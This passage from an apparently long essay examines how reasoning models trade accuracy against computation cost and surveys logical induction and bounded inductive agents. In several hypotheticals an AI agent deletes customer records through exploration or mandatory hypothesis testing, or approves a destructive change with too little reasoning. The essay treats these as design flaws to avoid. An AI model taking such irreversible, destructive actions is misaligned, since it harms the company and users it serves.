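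The reward also differs from the value of computation because it can be positive even when reasoning doesn't change the model's answer. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the chain gets a reward of 0.41 before the length penalty. But a model that always gives its most probable answer would have given the same answer without the reasoning. Under Protos's formula, computation that can't change the choice has no value.

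Developers have since tried simpler rewards. The most straightforward one, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) defines it, gives a correct answer of L tokens a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong answer 0. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a model has little reason to give up early on a question it will almost certainly get wrong.

*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. One remedy is the Adaptive Length Penalty, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The method estimates difficulty from how often the model solves a question in several attempts, then penalizes each token more on easy questions and less on hard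 ones.

The size of the length penalty also has large effects. *ExpThink* (2026) varied it for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, a long correct answer earned no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short answers. Compared with the penalty the researchers chose, a weaker one raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on most benchmarks but made answers over 50% longer. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found a similar trade-off for models trained on decision problems. Penalizing length beyond 512 tokens roughly halved the amount of reasoning and cut accuracy on one test from 61.7% to 52.9%. Without the penalty, however, about a third of the attempts hit the 4,096-token limit before they finished.

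Training a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly can also make it stop reasoning on every question, however complex. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports this failure and prevents it by changing the reward for that choice.

### Too much reasoning and too little

Wrong answers tend to be long, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard questions could produce both. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. Wang and colleagues concluded that models abandon promising ideas too early, so a long response can still contain too little reasoning about the ideas that matter. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a better test of whether length affects accuracy, which is to give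 the same model the same question with randomly assigned reasoning budgets and see whether its chance of success changes.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoid much of the problem by cutting a single reasoning chain at many points. At each point they make the model answer 16 times and record how often it is right. They tested six open models of the 2025 generation (GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three versions of DeepSeek-R1) on mathematics, science and programming questions. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 percentage points below that peak.

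The 9 points probably overstate the harm. Guan and colleagues pick the best position in hindsight, and with only 16 answers at each position, some will look good by luck. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% at all of 33 positions along a chain. The luckiest position will show about 12 correct answers out of 16, or 75%, and accuracy will seem to drop 25 points over the rest of the chain even though it never changed. Averaging over many chains doesn't remove this bias.

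Extra reasoning more clearly wastes tokens than harms accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, 79% of the tokens came after the best stopping point, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this verbose overthinking and distinguishes it from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the correct answer and then changes it to a wrong one. It found that these changes came mainly from errors in logic or in reading images, and less from errors in arithmetic.

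More reasoning also reliably hurts on some tasks, though researchers have had to look for them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks to find where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, but found no such fall on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler benchmarks and hurt performance only on complex ones.

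Sun and colleagues studied newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5. Several of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells computation for running models. To measure waste, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, some models cost up to 42 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. On a set of software repairs, the average cost for GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24, largely because it made about twice as many calls.

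Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks it could solve at any setting, GPT-5.6-luna cost over four times as much without reasoning as with low effort, averaging 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. Penalizing only reasoning tokens can therefore shift spending elsewhere. De Sabbata and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem and said that a reward for agents would need to include the cost of using tools.

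Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but not always. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, it solved five tasks it had failed before but failed eight it had solved. But Sun and colleagues ran each task only once at each effort level, and further runs suggested that such reversals happen about as often as expected by chance.

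### Does training find the best program?

A length-penalized reward closely resembles the objective in bounded optimality. Much like Icard's V(π), it scores a program by its average results minus a penalty, and the trained model doesn't have to calculate the value of each token as it works. But even with the right objective, training isn't guaranteed to find the program that maximizes it, because training improves the starting model in small steps. AdaThinking-E's collapse shows that this process can produce a bad model.

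Guan and colleagues calculated that, with perfect hindsight, a method that stops each reasoning chain at its best point could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14% of the tokens. If the method had to set one budget per question for all the chains, it would need 35%, and if it could only choose between full reasoning and none, it would need 71%. The difference arises because chains for the same question can need very different lengths. All the published methods the team tested did worse than these limits.

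Guan and colleagues' limits assume hindsight, which no program has, so that comparison doesn't show that the published methods fall short of bounded optimality. The best feasible program would perform somewhere between those methods and the limits, but nobody knows where. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models already contain usable information about when to stop, which the usual way of sampling text hides. If they are right, some of the gap between the published methods and the limits can be closed.

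It is much easier to show that a program isn't optimal, since that takes only one better program for the same machine. For example, in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4 families exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could skip questions or answer them in any order, but they mostly worked through them in the order given and spent most of the budget on the early ones. On the 20-question exams, every model would have scored higher, by an average of 5 points, if it had answered each question separately with a twentieth of the budget.

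Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with each other, so not all of the 5 points come from better budgeting. If the models were never trained to divide a budget among questions, they may also come closer to optimal on single questions.

When Fan and colleagues prompted the models to plan, most covered more questions but didn't choose better ones. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports more success with an agent that has an explicit step for deciding which work to do next. With three frontier models, this agent beat the ordinary one in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

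Sun and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, which starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an external check finds that the first attempt failed. For GPT-5.6-sol on the terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest effort. When a model instead chose its own effort level from the task description, it did no better overall than a random choice. The comparison gives the retry rule an advantage over fixed high effort, which has no reliable check and no second attempt. Where such a check exists, though, the retry rule combined with the check is a better program than fixed high effort.

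### Whose costs count?

A price per token has to represent the actual consequences of generating that token. The company running the model uses processor time and electricity, while the user pays a bill and waits. The delay may also cause harm that appears on nobody's bill, such as a patient's condition getting worse.

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of waiting by valuing the user's time at the average American wage, $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-terra on the terminal tasks, waiting makes up over 80% of the total cost. Compared with fixed extra-high effort, the retry rule saves 4.8% on the bill alone and 19.5% when the cost of waiting is included. The waiting estimate assumes the user gets nothing else done in the meantime, which will often be false. Still, waiting clearly has a different cost for someone watching the screen than for someone who leaves the agent running overnight.

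Users also can't easily judge how much reasoning to buy. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the customer can't tell even afterwards whether the work was necessary. A user who gets a correct answer still doesn't know whether a cheaper setting would have produced it. A provider that charges by the token earns more when models reason for longer, and one that charges a flat monthly fee earns more when they stop early, so neither can be relied on to choose the amount of reasoning that best serves the user.

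Deadlines make the mismatch worse. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide what to do with simulated laboratory samples, where accepting a good sample is worth 1 and accepting a bad one loses 1. Reasoning first reduced the average loss from poor decisions from 0.268 to 0.057. If a good sample were worth a dollar, that would be a gain of 21 cents per decision for about a fortieth of a cent in extra tokens. (For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, they detected no improvement.)

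A separate set of accept-or-reject decisions had a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system rejected the sample if Haiku had not answered. The late answers would have been worth about 0.25 each on average, compared with about 0.05 for those that arrived in time. Haiku reasoned longest on the samples where its answer would have helped most, so the deadline discarded those answers. On this set, reasoning delivered less than half the value of answering immediately, though a smaller repeat didn't reproduce that ranking. No plausible token price would have given the model a reason to answer sooner, because the tokens cost almost nothing.

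Requests from other users can also delay a model's answers. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a Qwen3 model on one processor from 8 to 56, its total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### A rare decision at the routine price

Suppose a model approves or rejects changes to a company's database. It is right 95% of the time with 200 tokens of reasoning and 99% with 2,000. A mistake usually costs $1 to fix. Each token costs $0.0001, including the cost of waiting, so short reasoning costs $0.02 and long reasoning costs $0.20.

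For a routine change, long reasoning prevents 0.04 × $1 = $0.04 of expected damage but costs an extra $0.18, so the model should reason briefly. The simple reward from earlier, with γ = 0.0001, trains the model to do this because short reasoning earns 0.95 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.931 on average, while long reasoning earns 0.99 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.792.

Now suppose that one change in 1,000 could destroy customer records, so that a mistake costs $10,000. The accuracies are the same as before. Long reasoning would prevent 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 of expected damage for the same $0.18. But the reward in training was 1 for any correct answer, so the model has learned to spend 200 tokens here too. These are the expected costs for 1,000 changes, one of them dangerous:

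| Policy | Mistakes | Tokens and waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | $550 | $20 | $570 |
| Always long | $110 | $200 | $310 |
| Long only for the dangerous change | $150 | $20 | $170 |

A developer who noticed this could lower the price until the model always reasoned for longer, which would save $260. But if fewer than about one in 2,900 changes were dangerous, always reasoning briefly would be the better fixed policy, even though the model would still lose $400 on each dangerous change to save 18 cents. No single price can avoid this problem when the stakes vary and the reward ignores them.

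Whether the short answer is a failure of bounded optimality depends on what the model could have noticed. If nothing in the request distinguished the dangerous change from the others, no program could have treated it differently. If the request was to "delete all customer records", a better program was available. For example, the model could spend 50 tokens checking each request for danger. If it recognized nine out of ten dangerous changes and raised no false alarms, the total would be about $215, far better than under either fixed policy.

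Such a check is useful only if the model acts on the answer, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In Fan and colleagues' exams, which showed the point value beside each question, the correlation between a question's value and the number of tokens models spent on it was 0.00 for exams with five questions and only 0.11 for exams with 20. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) reports an experiment in which models assigned tasks while weighing accuracy against workers' enjoyment. Nine of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure used fewer tokens when the stakes were high. High stakes can make the choice more obvious, so using fewer tokens isn't necessarily a mistake, and the analysis was exploratory. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assume models will think harder when more depends on the answer.

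Adjusting the length penalty for difficulty doesn't solve the problem. The Adaptive Length Penalty would treat the dangerous change as easy, because the model gets it right 95% of the time, and would heavily penalize reasoning about it. The reward has to include the stakes, for example by subtracting 10,000 for a mistake on a dangerous change and 1 for a mistake on a routine one. Someone then has to estimate those losses and include enough dangerous cases in training for the model to learn from them.

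The retry rule is also risky here because it relies on checking for failure after the attempt with short reasoning, which may already have deleted the records by then. The developer would have to run that attempt on a copy of the database first, or require long reasoning before any irreversible change.

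## Betting on mathematical facts that have not been computed

An agent that stops computing early still has to act, so it needs some credence in the results it did not compute. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a sure payment of 0.6 or gamble on a remote binary digit of π. A decimal version of the gamble is a ticket that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even and nothing if it is odd.

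A logically omniscient agent has a credence of either 1 or 0 that the digit is even, so it takes the ticket if the credence is 1 and the sure payment if it is 0. A bounded agent cannot calculate that digit. Half of the ten possible digits are even, and nobody knows a quick way to guess remote digits of π better than chance, so a credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable. The ticket then has an expected value of about 0.5, so the agent should take the sure payment of 0.6.

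Almost everyone would agree with this advice, but the standard theory of credences doesn't allow it.

### Why the axioms rule out one half

The problem comes from the rule that logical truths get a credence of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes several versions of this rule. The narrowest covers only the truths of propositional logic, and a claim about a digit of π isn't one. Stronger versions cover every logical truth, so an agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can't give such a claim a credence of 0.5.

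*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is strange, because if the digit is even, an ideal agent must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The narrow version, which covers only propositional logic, doesn't help much, because some propositional truths are also too hard to find, such as large versions of the pigeonhole problem.

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for certain. Suppose the ticket pays $1 if the digit is even, and the agent will buy it for 49 cents or sell it for 51. If the digit is odd, a bookie sells the agent a ticket and keeps the 49 cents. If it is even, the bookie buys one for 51 cents and collects $1. The agent loses either way, but only because the bookie knows whether the digit is odd or even. A bookie with no more computing power than the agent would have to guess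 and would lose about as often as win.

By contrast, the earlier agent had credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in a proposition and its negation, so anyone who could add the two numbers could take its money. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the standard Dutch book needs only a bookie who knows some logical fact that the agent doesn't. Losing to such a bookie seems no more irrational than losing a bet on a horse race to someone who has already seen the result.

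### Credences that change with thinking

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent should be required to give a logical truth a credence of 1 only once it knows that the statement is a logical truth. This permits a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even, but it also permits 0.99, which would lead the agent to turn down the sure 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't determine what the credence should be before anyone has a proof.

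An agent can sometimes use a theorem to estimate the probability of a mathematical fact it hasn't computed. Lipman's bet pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number isn't prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in 1,150 numbers of that size is prime, so the bet is worth about $199.83 to someone who hasn't examined the number. If they notice that its last digit is odd, the chance that it is prime doubles to about 1 in 575. If they then find that 3 doesn't divide it, the chance rises to about 1 in 383.

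When an agent computes a fact about a number it already knew, its credence in that fact may change, but it learns nothing new about the world. Conditionalization can't describe this change, because an ideal agent's credence would have been 0 or 1 from the start. I. J. Good called such changing estimates "dynamic probabilities" in 1977. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, explains that these estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying those laws also takes computation.

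Scientists change their credences this way too. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian could not have raised its credence in response to Einstein's result, because it would already have known about the orbit and what every theory implied.

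Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 treating "the theory implies the shift" as a further proposition that the agent can be uncertain about. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.3 in the theory, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory implies the shift if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Discovering the implication raises the physicist's credence in the theory to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or about 0.81. But Garber's agent still has to be perfect at propositional logic. Haim Gaifman relaxed the requirements further in 2004, asking for coherence only within a limited set of sentences that the agent is considering.

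These proposals loosen the axioms without replacing the argument that supported them. One replacement argument keeps the bookies but limits their computing power. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) discusses arbitrage by traders with limited computational resources as part of a model of fair bets on unproven statements. Garrabrant and colleagues had already built a complete theory, called logical induction, on a similar idea.

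### A market in theorems

In logical induction, a reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the credence is 0.5, the price is 50 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slower deductive process produces theorems. By day n, for example, that process might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

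A trader is a program that takes the day and the prices as input and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that can do some arithmetic and treats unproven conjectures as doubtful. It buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each and one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net payment of $2.47.

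Each assignment of true or false to the sentences gives a trader's holdings a value. On day n, only assignments that obey propositional logic and agree with the theorems proved so far count. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the assignments that count on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100, the trader has spent $50 by then, which is the most it could have lost. Every share it buys afterwards is certain to gain 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

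A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The logical induction criterion adapts the Dutch book argument by placing two restrictions on the bookie, who must compute its bets quickly and must be able to win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. An expert who knows one digit of π can take 50 cents from a logical inductor, but that doesn't count as exploitation because the gain is limited.

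The method of valuing holdings also handles sentences that no proof will settle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that if a market paid out only on proved sentences, its prices would predict provability rather than truth. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, every remaining assignment of truth values makes at least one of A and B true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. A trader that could keep doing this would exploit the market, even though neither sentence ever pays out.

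### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm has to find prices that the traders can't beat, even though the traders choose their trades after seeing the prices.

It isn't obvious that such prices exist. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, X is true and a share of X is worth $1; otherwise, X is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would therefore profit at every price.

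Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the number of shares traded to vary continuously with prices, without sudden jumps. If a continuous trader buys X at 40 cents and sells it at 60, it must do neither at some price in between. A theorem about fixed points of continuous functions extends this result to many sentences at once. On day n, the algorithm searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one close enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the trader's gains over all days total at most $1.

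The algorithm combines all the traders into one large trader and sets prices for that trader. Suppose one trader buys 2 × (0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and another buys 1 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. Their trades cancel when p is 0.6, so the price is an average of their estimates, 0.7 and 0.4, with twice the weight on the first.

The large trader adds more of these programs each day. It includes a version of each one with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and each version stops trading before it can lose more than its budget. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᵇ. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the versions can never lose more than that in total after weighting. Since the large trader gains at most $1, the winning versions can gain at most $3 between them, after weighting. Trader 3 with a budget of $5 has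 a weight of 1/256, so it can gain at most $768 before weighting. Because this limit is finite, trader 3 doesn't exploit the market.

The search makes the algorithm too slow to be practical. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ price lists to try, and the algorithm needs more sentences and finer prices as the days pass.

A better search would help, but no logical inductor for arithmetic can be as fast as the traders it guards against. If an efficient program computed the prices, a trader could run that program to work out today's price for X, and so know whether X was true. It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, without reacting to the price, and gain at least 50 cents every time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

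### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the theorems are proved the same way, by showing that a bad pattern of prices would let some efficient trader profit forever.

| Bad pattern of prices | How a trader would profit | Result for a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence keeps moving between below 40 cents and above 60 | Buy low, sell high, and gain 20 cents each time | The price of every sentence settles down to a limit |
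| A theorem stays below $1 after its proof appears | Buy a share every day | The price of every theorem approaches $1 |
| A and B can't both be true, but their prices don't add up to the price of "A or B" | Buy the cheaper side and sell the dearer one | Prices obey the laws of probability in the limit |
| Claims that remote digits of π are even stay well below 50 cents | Buy them, since about half are true | The price of each new claim approaches 50 cents |

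The last row needs a careful statement. Suppose the claim for day n is that digit number 2ⁿ of π is even. If no efficient method can find a pattern in those digits, the price on day n of that day's claim gets closer and closer to 50 cents. (Digit number n would not do, because an efficient trader has time to calculate it.)

Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a program takes an extremely long time to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that its output is always one of these numbers. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input. But a trader can easily write down one sentence a day of the form "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" and buy it whenever it is cheap. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence must therefore be close to $1 by day n once n is large enough, even if the proof takes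 a trillion days.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's work with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience, some of which go back to Good and Savage. Its algorithm was designed to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice. It turned out to have ten others, including calibration, accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and trust in its later beliefs over its present ones. Getting so many properties that weren't designed in is good evidence for the definition behind the algorithm.

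Two of the algorithm's missing properties matter a lot for a bounded agent: efficient use of computing time and a way to concentrate on the facts that bear on a decision. Savage's question about the effort thinking takes therefore remains unanswered.

The theorems are also about the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad prices, so a logical inductor may price every claim about digits at 99 cents for its first million days. The criterion also doesn't restrict today's price for a claim about a single digit, such as digit number 10¹⁰⁰, though that price will eventually reach 0 or 1 after the deductive process has calculated the digit. The case for a credence of 0.5 in this digit still depends on the judgment that it is like other remote digits, which an agent has to bring to the problem or have already learned.

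### Five or ten

Suppose an agent has a logical inductor whose prices are already sensible. The agent can then choose the act with the highest expected utility according to those prices. This works for the ticket, which has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the 0.6 instead.

Maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities can fail when one of the uncertain mathematical facts is the agent's own choice. If the agent is a program, its output follows from its code, so the logical inductor assigns probabilities to that output as well. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Scott Garrabrant pointed out this problem in 2017.

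His simplest case is a version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of what it takes, so 5 gives 0.5, 10 gives 1, and it should obviously take 10. It compares its expected utility if it takes 5 with its expected utility if it takes 10, and chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

But some logical inductors make the agent take 5 every time. The expected utility of taking 10 comes from conditional bets, which pay according to the utility if the agent takes 10 and return everyone's money if it doesn't. This can happen when one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets heavily that taking 5 gives 0.5, which is true, and that taking 10 gives close to 0, which is false. The agent compares 0.5 with nearly 0 and takes 5.

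The trader's first bet was accurate, and the second is void because the agent didn't take 10. A rival trader who knows better can buy the conditional bet on 10 for, say, 0.02, hoping to receive 1, but only gets the 0.02 back. The wealthy trader loses no money to the rival, so it can do the same thing the next day, and the agent never learns that its estimate for 10 is wrong.

The definition of the problem is enough to prove that taking 10 gives a utility of 1, so the agent chooses correctly here if the designer makes the prices respect such proofs immediately. But the example is a simple stand-in for problems in which the agent can't prove what its acts lead to and has to learn from experience. In those problems it needs some experience of both acts, and it never gets any of the act it rejects.

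A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes each act regardless of its estimates. If it takes each act at least 1% of the time, the bets on 10 sometimes pay out, the wealthy trader loses its money, and the agent learns to take 10 almost all the rest of the time. This may be fine for small sums, but it is a terrible policy for an agent that could delete a company's customer records, because the agent would do so about once in every 100 decisions.

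Exploration can also lead an agent to adopt a worse policy. Suppose the agent's reward is the number it takes plus 100 times the probability the market assigned to its taking 5. An agent that takes 5 in 99% of cases usually gets 5 + 99 = 104, and one that takes 10 in 99% of cases usually gets 10 + 1 = 11. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day its prediction is the same whichever number the agent takes. Taking 10 therefore always yields 5 more than taking 5 would have that day. The agent learns from exploring to take 10, and ends up with about 11.

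Some people would not call this a mistake, since the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses. Philosophers have argued about such cases, known as Newcomb's problem, since the 1960s, and computational limits don't settle the question. But a designer who wanted the agent to earn as much as possible would build one that takes 5.

### Choosing as if one had not yet computed

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns results the agent already has. Suppose the agent has just computed a digit of π, while a predictor that is otherwise far more powerful has not computed that digit and considers odd and even equally likely. As before, the agent chooses to receive either 5 or 10. It also gets 100 if the digit is even and the predictor expects that the agent would have chosen 5 had the digit been odd.

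| Policy | Reward if odd | Reward if even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if odd, 10 if even | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

Before computing the digit, the agent prefers the second policy. Afterwards, if the digit is odd, taking 5 instead of 10 only loses 5, since the extra 100 is available only when the digit is even. If the digit is even, the agent can no longer change what it would have done if it had been odd. An agent that reconsiders after computing will therefore always take 10, and the predictor will expect this.

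The problem also arises in ordinary games such as poker. A player who bets only with good cards reveals the strength of her hand to her opponents. She would do better to adopt a policy of sometimes betting with bad cards, and to follow it even when she knows her current hand is bad.

A Bayesian agent that had learned the result of a coin toss could handle this by going back to its prior, the credences it had before the toss, and choosing the best policy according to them. A logical inductor has only a series of daily prices instead of such a prior, and each day's prices reflect many computations at once. If it went back to the prices from before it knew the digit, it would also discard everything else it had worked out since. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine logical uncertainty with choosing a policy in advance.

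Someone might question whether the agent should want to, because if the digit is odd, it could never have been even, and the 100 belongs to a mathematically impossible situation. A coin could at least have landed the other way. I think this objection has some force for an agent choosing one act, but much less for a designer who must write the program before anyone knows the digit, or who expects the program to face many digits, about half of them even. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, the program with the second policy is better.

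### Judging estimates by the rewards they lead to

Oesterheld and colleagues take another approach to the first obstacle. Their theory applies to an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, and it never refers to the reward that another option would have given.

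The agent also has a set of hypotheses, which could be all the programs that run within a certain time limit. On each problem, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by choosing what it recommended. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of the rewards on those tests minus the promised rewards, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

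The first condition is weak by itself, since an agent could satisfy it by always estimating 0. The second stops the agent from ignoring a good hypothesis. Together they determine the choice between the sure 0.6 and the ticket, if the agent faces that choice repeatedly with a new remote digit each time.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. That promise is right every time, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must receive 0.6 on average. If the agent can't predict the digits, tickets pay only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure payment in nearly every round.

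If a hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.7, the agent has to keep testing it, because 0.7 is more than the sure payment of 0.6. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by an average of 0.2. The tests can become rare, however. If the agent tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds. These tests lose it about 2 in total, compared with the 600,000 it would get by always taking the sure payment.

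If the sure payment is 0.4 instead, the agent must learn to buy tickets. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.49 earns slightly more than that on average, so its record improves and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

The agent also solves the five-and-ten problem. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 1, it receives that reward, and it is not allowed to reject the hypothesis forever without testing it. The agent therefore ends up taking 10 in almost every round. The wealthy trader's false estimate could persist only because the agent never tried the other option.

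Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one that holds an auction among its hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's option and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth when it wins and soon has too little left to win again.

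Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that the agent can test it again. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the combined total for all hypotheses is only about 12 after 1,000 rounds and 24 after a million. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation per round shrinks toward 0.

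This agent needs more time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. It can't be as fast as they are, for a reason like the one that makes logical inductors slow. If it were, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and promise a little more than the agent's estimate. The agent would then keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

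Oesterheld and colleagues prove two guarantees about an agent's long-run average reward, assuming that its hypotheses include everything computable within the time limit. If an easily identified option always pays at least a certain amount, which the agent can efficiently compute, the agent will average at least that much. The agent will also average at least as much as an option whose payoffs have a computable average but are otherwise unpredictable to an agent with its computing power, as the payoffs of tickets on digits of π seem to be.

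The first guarantee holds even when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Even an omniscient agent can't always pick the better option here, because whichever option it picks, the other is worth more. The bounded agent learns that the second option pays 0 whenever it takes it, so it settles on the first.

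The second obstacle remains because Oesterheld and colleagues want the agent to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of later rounds. When the digit is odd, taking 10 always gives a higher reward in that round than taking 5. A hypothesis that predicts this will be accurate, so the agent will learn to follow it.

### What a long-run guarantee leaves open

An agent can meet the conditions even if it chooses arbitrarily for the first million rounds and improves only afterwards. The conditions also don't determine what to do with a single ticket, or with ten hours on a particular computer. Oesterheld and colleagues accept these limits. They argue that no theory could specify how best to use a given amount of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, so one has to settle for an agent that learns.

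Oesterheld and colleagues have a general recipe for building their agents, which bounded optimality lacks. But their agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit, while bounded optimality also counts early mistakes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* makes a similar criticism of logical induction, which doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

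The requirement to keep testing is harder to accept when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends deleting the customer records and predicts a reward of 1. As long as the agent's own estimate is below 1, the agent has to keep deleting the records to show that the prediction is false. The tests can be arbitrarily rare, but the first one may put the company out of business. The theory allows for a low reward in one round, which later rounds can outweigh, but not for a mistake that reduces the rewards available in later rounds. A designer would have to exclude such hypotheses, which requires knowing in advance which acts are too dangerous to try.

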